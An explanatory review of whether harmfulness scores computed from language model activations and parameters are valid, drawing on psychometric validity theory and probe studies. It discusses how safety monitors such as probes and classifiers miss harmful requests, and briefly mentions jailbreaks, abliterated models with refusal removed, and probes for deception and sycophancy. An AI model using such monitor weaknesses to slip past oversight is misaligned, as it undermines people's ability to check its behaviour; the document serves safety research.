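# Do internal harmfulness scores measure harmfulness? Validating safety metrics computed from a model's activations and parameters

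## Internal safety scores and what makes a measurement valid

An internal safety score is a number that researchers compute from a language model's activations or parameters and interpret as a measure of harmfulness or safety. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and parameters are the numbers set during training. A score may track harmfulness, or it may track something that happens to accompany harmfulness in the data, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. Psychologists have worked on this kind of measurement problem since the 1950s.

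A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. From the final token's vector at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

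All of this is arithmetic, and the parameters (or weights) are the numbers that determine how the model transforms its input. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same whatever a user types, while the activations differ with every prompt. Developers usually add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. Anyone with access to the parameters can later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning either changes the original parameters or keeps them fixed and adds a small set of new matrices, called a LoRA adapter.

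### Why look inside

The obvious way to check a model's safety is to send it harmful requests and read the answers. This can show that a safeguard fails, but not why it fails, which components are responsible, or how to fix them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), gives the hypothetical example of testers who discover that a model provides bomb-making instructions when the user threatens to delete it.

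Another motive is to save compute. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from activations. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation, far less than a second language model that reads every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that work on text. A more ambitious motive is the hope that a model's representations may contain safety-relevant structure that is easier to read off than to draw out in behaviour. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes this as a common premise of safety probing.

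So far the gains look smaller than hoped. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently outperform those with text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews four lines of work and finds that internal access helps less than people had hoped when the answer is already clear from the transcript. In one of them, a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, the best text-only tools beat the tools that read internals. These results concern usefulness, though, and a score could measure harmfulness accurately but still add nothing to a careful reading of the conversation.

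### What a harmfulness score could be about

Suppose a user types "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", a routine programming question, and a probe gives it a harmfulness score of 0.8 out of 1. We can't call that score an error until we know what it measures. It could measure at least six different things, and evidence that it measures one of them may be irrelevant to whether it measures another.

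| What the score might measure | What evidence would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the request | Careful human labels, on requests whose topic and wording do not give the label away |
| Harmfulness of the reply | Labels on replies, including harmless replies to harmful requests |
| The model's own judgment of the request | Cases where the model's internal state and the human label come apart, and experiments that change the state |
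| Readiness to refuse | How often the model refuses when it answers the same request many times |
| A parameter's importance to safe behaviour | What happens to safe behaviour, and to other abilities, when researchers remove the parameter |
| The tendency of a whole fine-tuned model | Harmful behaviour across many fine-tuned models, in tests separate from the score |

The harmfulness of a request depends on its text and on the world, so it is the same whichever model reads it. A model's judgment of the request can be mistaken. "Judgment" here means an internal state that varies with how harmful the model registers the request to be, and it doesn't imply awareness. If the model mistakes the Linux question for a violent one, a score of 0.8 may measure the model's judgment very accurately even though it is a bad measurement of the request's harmfulness.

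Readiness to refuse is also a separate property. A model may internally represent a request as harmful and still comply because a clever prompt has suppressed the refusal, and experiments have separated harmfulness from refusal inside models. With parameters, the typical mistake is to confuse importance to safety with importance to the model's general functioning. Removing a parameter may stop the model from refusing simply because the model can no longer write a sentence. For whole models, the unit of evidence is the model, so ten thousand prompts sent to one fine-tuned model are still a sample of one.

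The harmfulness of a request has no single agreed meaning. People disagree, for example, about whether a detailed account of a historical poisoning is harmful, and about whether the answer depends on who is asking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, uses "harmlessness" as its example of a contested definition. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes disputes about how best to measure an agreed concept from disputes about which concept people should care about. The second kind are disputes over values, which measurement can't settle. When two research groups' probes disagree, the groups may be having either kind of dispute.

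### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who asked what justifies treating a test score as a measure of something nobody can observe. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to be reflected in test performance. Anxiety proneness is one of its examples. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures anxiety proneness. The test might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail.

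More correlations help decide what the test measures. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but it shows almost no relation to social class or career aims. A test of ambition should be related to both, so that interpretation becomes less likely. A construct gets its meaning from its place in what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the system of laws that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe.

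They also thought of validity as a matter of degree, and sometimes one can put rough bounds on it. A squared correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which then lies between 36 and 84 per cent.

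In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treated validity as a property of how people interpret a score and the actions they base on it, not of the test itself. He named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow, as with a harmfulness probe whose training examples all concern drugs and weapons. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the measure also picks up something else, as when the same probe responds to blunt phrasing. Kane (2013) developed this approach further in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected much of it as an unnecessary concern with meaning and correlation. On their view, a valid test of an attribute requires only that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the scores.

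Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three positions as foundations for testing language models. He writes about abilities such as reasoning, but the comparison applies fairly directly to harmfulness.

On the nomological account, researchers would have to write down in advance how a harmfulness score should behave, then test those predictions. The score should rise as a request becomes more dangerous and have little to do with the request's length or language. It should correlate with refusal, but imperfectly, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. If a prediction fails, either the score or the theory of harmfulness could be wrong. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark before the theory because he considers benchmark design still immature, and there seems to be little reason to trust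 probes more.

The inferential account of Messick and Kane starts from how a score will be used. If a company blocks every request that scores above 0.7, it needs evidence for each step between the score and the decision, gathered on the kind of traffic it receives, and it has to consider the effects on people it blocks by mistake. Using the same score to rank fine-tuned models would require a new argument. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what the construct is.

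The causal account is the most demanding because it requires showing that the attribute exists and that changing it changes the score. Freiesleben doubts that this is feasible for reasoning. Interpretability research might in principle find internal structures that realise an ability, but he considers its successes fragmentary and mostly narrow, such as finding mechanisms for a particular place or for addition. He therefore prefers the nomological account.

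His doubts weigh somewhat less against internal scores, since researchers can edit an activation and watch what the model does next, which no psychologist can do with anxiety. But Borsboom and colleagues require that the attribute affect the score. If the attribute is the harmfulness of the request, researchers need to edit the request and hold everything else fixed. Editing the activation tests whether the internal state affects behaviour, which matters if the score is supposed to capture the model's own judgment or its readiness to refuse. A state that a probe can read may not affect behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested for both readability and effect on behaviour across 48 combinations of model size and training stage. Early in training, probes could already read the property being studied almost perfectly at every size. Pushing activations along the probes' directions had no effect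 in 43 of the 48 cases and backfired in four.

### Kinds of evidence

The three accounts differ on what validity is, but in practice they rely on much the same types of evidence. These types are easy to tell apart using a thermometer as an example.

A score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when irrelevant features of the measurement change. For example, two readings of a child's temperature taken within a minute should nearly match. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of a person's height as $\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$, where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in the $n$th attempt. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the average of repeated measurements approaches $h$. A thermometer that always reads one degree high gives consistent readings, but averaging them does not remove the error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies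 measurement theory to language models that grade other models' answers, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

Poor reliability alone can invalidate a score. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But how stable a score should be depends on what it is meant to measure. Changing the model's standing instructions shouldn't change how harmful a request is, though it might properly change how ready the model is to refuse.

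Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. An ear thermometer and an oral one work differently, so if they agree, body temperature explains the agreement better than a quirk of either device does. The methods have to be different. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two models for predicting reoffending may agree closely because both treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes, in which case the agreement hides the flaw.

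Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not change with a different construct when the target is held fixed. A thermometer's reading of a healthy child, for example, should barely change when the child moves from a cold room to a warm one. For a harmfulness score, the equivalent of room temperature is a nuisance attribute, such as topic or phrasing, that is distinct from harmfulness but often correlated with it. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a standard design that checks for convergent and discriminant evidence together.

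Predictive evidence shows that a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. For example, a later blood test should be more likely to find an infection in a patient with a high temperature. Machine learning researchers routinely train a classifier on some examples and test it on others from the same collection. Jacobs and Wallach point out that success on this kind of test is not predictive validity, though researchers can easily mistake it for that. The outcome has to be something that was not used to build the measure. A probe that correctly sorts unseen prompts from its own dataset has only been shown to generalise within that dataset.

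Thermometers also show how a measure can come to deserve more trust than the standard that first justified it. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people initially trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It turned out to be more consistent than touch and made other regularities clearer, and physics eventually explained why it worked. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Human labels serve as the initial standard for harmfulness scores, as touch did for thermometers. A score could in principle come to deserve more trust than the labels, but no comparable theory supports one yet, and a disagreement between the two is more likely to mean that the score is wrong.

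### Earlier uses of measurement theory in AI

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into the study of algorithmic fairness, where such mismatches had harmed people. Some American health systems picked patients for extra care with software that used future cost as a proxy for future need. Black patients had cost less than other patients with the same needs because they had worse access to care, and in one such system only 18 per cent of the patients the software selected were Black. The software may have predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong construct for identifying the patients who needed more care.

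Bean and colleagues, a team with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for safety concepts such as refusal and bias often did not. Sharing a format was more strongly associated with similar rankings than sharing a concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement may reflect a concept with several dimensions rather than a badly built test.

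A score can also pass some checks but fail the most important one. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 13 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Rewording the questions changed most models' answers no more than it changes people's, although reversing the order of the answer options changed them far more. The questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. But the scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks. For sexism and racism, the relationship was strongly negative, and models that gave more sexist answers on the questionnaire tended to write less sexist reference letters.

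All of that evidence comes from models' outputs. The closest precedent for internal scores is discouraging. In *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) cite earlier findings that bias measures computed from embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences inside a model, do not correlate with bias in the tasks the model later performs. They knew of no strong evidence that bias passes reliably from one layer of a model to the next, so they confined their framework to outputs.

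### Turning scores into decisions

Most studies of internal safety scores report results as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Imagine ten requests with these scores:

- harmful: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40
- harmless: 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10

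Pairing every harmful request with every harmless one gives 25 pairs. The harmful request has the higher score in 22 of them. In the other three, the harmful request scores 0.60 against 0.70, 0.40 against 0.70, and 0.40 against 0.50. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

A system that acts on the score also needs an operating threshold, the score above which it treats a request as harmful. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests scoring above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests scoring above it. Lowering the threshold usually raises both rates and never reduces either.

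| Operating threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay constant while a system that uses a fixed threshold starts missing more harmful requests. Suppose a new prompt format lowers all ten scores by 0.3. The order and the AUROC of 0.88 stay the same, but a threshold of 0.55 now catches two harmful requests instead of four.

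A high AUROC also doesn't show which construct the score measures. If the five harmful requests were all about explosives and the five harmless ones all about baking, a score that detected only the topic could reach an AUROC of 1. Cronbach and Meehl were wary of results that good. Test designers of their day chose intelligence questions partly because older children did better on them, but Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a question that correlated 0.95 with age would "surely be suspect".

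## How a harmfulness score is computed from activations

Most harmfulness scores based on activations come from the same basic procedure. Researchers run a model on texts they consider harmful and texts they consider harmless, then look for a vector in activation space along which the activations of the two groups differ, called a harmfulness direction. They score a new text by how far its activation lies along that vector.

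| Step | What the experimenter chooses |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect texts | The sources, the labels, how many texts, how to clean them |
| 2. Run the model | Which model, and whether to wrap each text in the model's chat format |
| 3. Pick a place to read | The layer, and which vector within the layer |
| 4. Reduce each text to one vector | A single token's activation, or a summary of many |
| 5. Fit a direction | The fitting method and its settings |
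| 6. Score new texts | The scoring formula and the operating threshold |

Two prompt formats, 32 layers, three places to read activations within each layer, four ways of combining tokens and three fitting methods already give 2 × 32 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 2,304 possible directions from one set of texts.

### From a text to a single vector

Researchers often take harmful requests from one public benchmark and harmless requests from another, and the two sets may differ in ways other than harmfulness. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier given only the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped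 the punctuation before doing anything else.

The next choice is the prompt format. Developers train chat models on messages wrapped in markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Adding these markers gives the model its usual kind of input. The last marker is also a convenient place to read activations, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply. When Llorente-Saguer read the last token in four chat models, adding the markers raised the share of harmful requests caught from 69 to 91 per cent, at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Base models have had no chat training and have no such format, so studies that compare them with chat models usually give both the bare text.

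To choose a layer, researchers usually fit a direction at every layer and keep the one that works best on a separate validation set. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers, harmful prompts scored near zero up to about layer 8. Their scores then rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above roughly 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, while harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. The best layer depends on the property being measured. In the same model, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, selected layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and layer 20 for whether a situation was high-stakes.

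A probe can also read different vectors within a layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. Most probes read the residual stream, but the evidence on whether they should is mixed. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes on the attention and MLP outputs scored 7 to 12 per cent higher than residual stream probes at detecting harmful requests about chemistry, on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit covering 20 domains, the choice of vector changed ordinary AUROC by no more than 0.004.

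A request of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, and the experimenter has to reduce them to one vector or one score, a step called pooling. The simplest method keeps only the last token's activation, which can depend on all the earlier tokens. Mean pooling averages over all the tokens, which can dilute a signal present in only a few. Max pooling keeps the strongest signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

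"Max pooling" can refer to two different calculations. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, define it as scoring every token and keeping the highest score. Llorente-Saguer takes the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, then scores the resulting vector. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the score is the sum of the coordinates. Each token scores 3, so the first method gives 3. The second method gives 6 because it scores the vector (3, 3), which belongs to neither token. For a linear score, mean pooling is unambiguous because averaging before or after scoring gives the same result.

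No pooling method is best for every task. In the compliance audit, last-token pooling had a mean AUROC of 0.95, against 0.88 for max pooling and 0.85 for mean pooling. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling was best for detecting environmental content, but max pooling was best for social and corporate governance content. Bajwa and Poesio offer a plausible explanation, which is that the best method depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Evidence that a conversation is high-stakes is spread throughout it, and their mean-pooled logistic probe scored 0.774 on new conversations, against 0.686 for the last-token version. Their sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in the final words, and there the last-token version scored 0.847, against 0.825 for the mean-pooled one.

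### Fitting the direction

Let $x_i$ be the pooled activation of text $i$. The difference-in-means method averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the average for the harmful texts and $\mu_{-}$ the average for the harmless ones. The score of a new activation $x$ is its projection onto the direction $v$, $s(x) = v \cdot x / \lVert v \rVert$. Some researchers also divide by the length of $x$, so that long activations don't score high merely because they are long. The result is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $v$. The choice of average seems to matter little. In the compliance audit, using medians or trimmed means changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

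A logistic probe chooses its direction to classify the training texts well. It turns an activation into a probability of harm:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Set $y_i = 1$ for harmful texts and $y_i = -1$ for harmless ones. Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

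The first term is small when the texts lie far on the correct side of the boundary. The second penalizes large weights, and the experimenter sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. The penalty matters because activations often have a thousand or more coordinates and training sets may contain only a few hundred texts, so many directions can separate the training data perfectly.

The two methods can disagree even when both are perfectly accurate. Imagine a model whose activations have only two coordinates, and four requests that differ in harmfulness and in formality:

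| Request | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, informal | (1, −2) | 1 | 2.12 |
| Harmful, formal | (5, 2) | 5 | 2.12 |
| Harmless, informal | (−5, −2) | −5 | −2.12 |
| Harmless, formal | (−1, 2) | −1 | −2.12 |

The harmful requests average (3, 0) and the harmless ones (−3, 0). The difference is (6, 0), so the difference-in-means score is the first coordinate. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can separate the groups, training a logistic probe with $\lambda = 0$ converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), and the score is the first coordinate minus the second, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The gap is 4.24, compared with 2 for difference-in-means. Both methods have an AUROC of 1 and classify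 all four requests correctly with a threshold of zero, but their directions are 45 degrees apart.

This happens because formality and harm overlap in this imaginary model. Making a request harmful moves its activation by (6, 0), and making it formal moves it by (4, 4). The difference-in-means direction follows the harm shift, so formality also raises the score. The logistic direction is at right angles to the formality shift, so formality doesn't affect its score. If a harmless request is twice as formal, with an activation of (3, 6), difference-in-means gives it a score of 3 and classifies it as harmful, while the logistic probe gives it −2.12 and classifies it as harmless.

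That makes the logistic probe the better detector here, but its direction is not the one along which harm moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, raised this problem for probes that detect true statements, and preferred difference-in-means for finding how a model represents truth. They also showed that multiplying $v$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, corrects for overlapping features. When both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds, given enough data. *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) proves that logistic regression without a penalty finds a direction less than 90 degrees from the difference in means whenever the two means differ, so the two directions are at least partly aligned.

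### Other kinds of score

An attention-pooled probe learns how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. It uses two trained vectors, $q$ and $u$, to give each token activation $a_t$ a weight proportional to $e^{q \cdot a_t}$ and a score $u \cdot a_t$. It scales the weights to add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the scores. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, 38 per cent of the weight fell on the word that repeated the user's mistake. Learning the weights does not always help. Their attention probe was the best of five at detecting high-stakes situations in data like its training set, with an AUROC of 0.996, but on real conversations it scored 0.755, below the mean-pooled logistic probe's 0.774. Attention probes can also raise too many false alarms on very long inputs.

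A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each dictionary vector, or feature, will correspond to a concept people can recognise. The experimenter must then choose which features count as safety features. *SAFER* (2025) applies the method to a reward model, which grades answers during another model's training. It selects features that differ strongly between preferred and rejected answers, uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and keeps those with the top rating. The score therefore depends partly on GPT-4o's interpretation of each feature. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fits a logistic probe to the features, using 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts and a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

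Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes in a direct comparison at Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

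Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations, which have different implications for validity. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent that the model does have. Or the model may have no such basic concept, in which case the successful linear probe was combining many others. Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test how well autoencoders break activations into concepts, since a probe limited to a few features might generalise no better even if the features were perfect. The objection seems right, but the result still counts against using a handful of these features as a harmfulness score.

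Concept vectors are difference-in-means directions computed from texts written to illustrate the concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories that share a setting but illustrate opposite concepts, such as honest goal pursuit and cheating a reward system. They used 1,036 concept pairs, with 1,000 stories per side, in five languages and ten genres. They averaged each story's activations over all tokens after the first 50, then subtracted one side's mean from the other's to get the vector. They define each vector by the pair because the same concept can give a different direction when its opposite changes. A vector for "harmful as opposed to harmless" may therefore differ from one for "harmful as opposed to helpful".

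Scherbakov and colleagues also found that a vector can classify new stories well even when it is built from too few stories to have a stable direction. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories was already between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9. The researchers then searched real conversations and web pages for high-scoring passages, and another language model confirmed at least one genuine example of every concept pair. The vectors can therefore find their concepts outside the stories, but this search doesn't measure how often a high score is wrong. The researchers warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

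### Harmful intent in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer's study (April 2026) makes a broad case for harmfulness directions. It covers four model families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3) in three versions each: a base model, a chat model, and an "abliterated" chat model, whose weights were edited to remove its ability to refuse. The twelve models are small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, but Llorente-Saguer found similar results when repeating part of the analysis on Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion.

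For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The test set had 670 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 harmless requests, including 250 from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The paper's abstract describes three harm benchmarks as held out, but only HarmBench and JailbreakBench were entirely held out, since the AdvBench test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

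The study compares three ways of fitting the score. The first uses the difference-in-means direction. The second starts from that direction and adjusts it to maximise a smoothed version of AUROC. The third uses the angle between an activation and a fitted direction.

| Fitting method | Mean AUROC | Harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
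| Difference-in-means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |

On the two new benchmarks, the mean AUROC of the best method never fell below 0.96, and the lowest figure for any single model was 0.941. Simpler scores did much worse. A text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds it, never had an AUROC above 0.67. A random direction reached 0.74 in one model, however, so 0.5 may be too low a baseline for judging a probe. (For these untrained scores, Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign whenever the AUROC was below 0.5.)

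The probe distinguished harmful requests from XSTest's harmless but dangerous-looking ones slightly better than from ordinary Alpaca instructions. This result is encouraging but may depend on the prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), similar probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Removing the models' ability to refuse made almost no difference to AUROC. Llorente-Saguer reports a change of 0.003 or less, although the paper's detailed results show drops of 0.007 for Qwen2.5 and 0.005 for Qwen3.5. The score therefore does not depend on the ability to refuse. Base models did about as well as chat models, so the requests are separable even without safety training. These results are consistent with models recognising harmful intent, but also with the score detecting the subject matter of harmful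 requests, which any language model would represent.

The table also shows that a method with a high AUROC can still be weak at detecting harmful requests. The top two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in the share of harmful requests they catch. AUROC counts all harmful-harmless pairs equally, whereas the threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate depends on the few harmless requests with the highest scores. If 2 per cent of harmless requests scored above every harmful one and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 0.98, but a threshold with 1 per cent false positives would catch nothing. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the Gemma-3 base model to the chat model, the AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the chat model's own direction, but the share of harmful requests caught was 17.5 per cent instead of 75.1.

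The problem also affects ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters rather than a probe. It had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same test but caught only 30.4 per cent of harmful requests. These detection rates are also imprecise, because the threshold depends on just seven or eight requests, one per cent of the 750 harmless ones. For the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the best method caught 71.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 45.5 to 84.0.

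Llorente-Saguer also tested whether different ways of reading the same activations give the same direction. In the four chat models, max pooling and last-token pooling gave directions about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, although each had an AUROC of about 0.99 on its own kind of activation. Removing the last-token direction from the activations and refitting lowered the last-token AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 but changed the max-pooled AUROC by no more than 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests under one way of extracting activations, and does not identify the feature the model itself uses. These measurements don't show whether the two directions are views of one feature or reflect separate features. The tests used only single English requests in plain form, and Llorente-Saguer thinks the method is most likely to fail on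 deliberately adversarial prompts.

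## Whether activation scores repeat when the prompts or the setup change

Researchers have tested the reliability of activation scores by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as numerical rounding and the wording around each test item. Rounding makes almost no difference to the scores for a fixed text, but rewording can produce a very different direction, and in one case it reversed the ranking of the models.

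### Running the same probe again

The smallest change is to run the same model and probe on the same text with the computer set up differently. Computers round numbers at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on the batch size, the number of texts processed together. The number format also affects the rounding, since 32-bit numbers carry more digits than 16-bit ones.

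*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often the verdicts of 768 probes changed with the batch size and number format, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 and tested it at sizes up to 16. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of their verdicts changed between runs. In the 32-bit format, changing only the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

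Probes that read the model's own output were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 per cent of verdicts differed between runs. Rounding sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the runs then produce different texts. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9 per cent of verdicts differed, compared with 0.15 per cent where they matched. Accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because the changed verdicts largely cancelled out, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss most of them.

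These probes classified film reviews and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding, because they operate at low false positive rates on harder cases. Even so, rounding looks like a minor problem for a probe that reads only the user's request. Khatri trained each probe once, so the experiment doesn't show how much a probe would change if retrained from a different random start.

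### New texts of the same kind

A larger change is to rebuild the direction from different texts. To measure split-half agreement, researchers randomly divide their texts into two halves, fit a direction to each half, and take the cosine similarity of the two directions. A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split sentiment data in half and measured how well the directions computed from the two halves agreed, separately for English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed about the same topic. They kept all the messages on a topic in the same half, so that shared subject matter couldn't inflate the agreement, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With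 last-token activations from four models, agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

Probes at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. In one Gemma model, agreement between the Yoruba directions was only 0.10, but a probe classified 62.5 per cent of new messages correctly. A direction can be useful for classification even if another sample would give a quite different one, as with the concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built from eight stories. The cause of the gap between languages is unclear, because the models split Yoruba words into more tokens and have probably also seen less Yoruba in training.

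Said and colleagues also found that directions fitted with difference-in-means agreed better across halves than those fitted with logistic regression in all 23 comparisons they could make.

A direction can also have high agreement while measuring the wrong property. For one model's mean-pooled Yoruba activations, the layer with the most repeatable direction had an agreement of 0.94, but that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Said and colleagues had anticipated this and excluded layers where the overlap with length was above 0.15.

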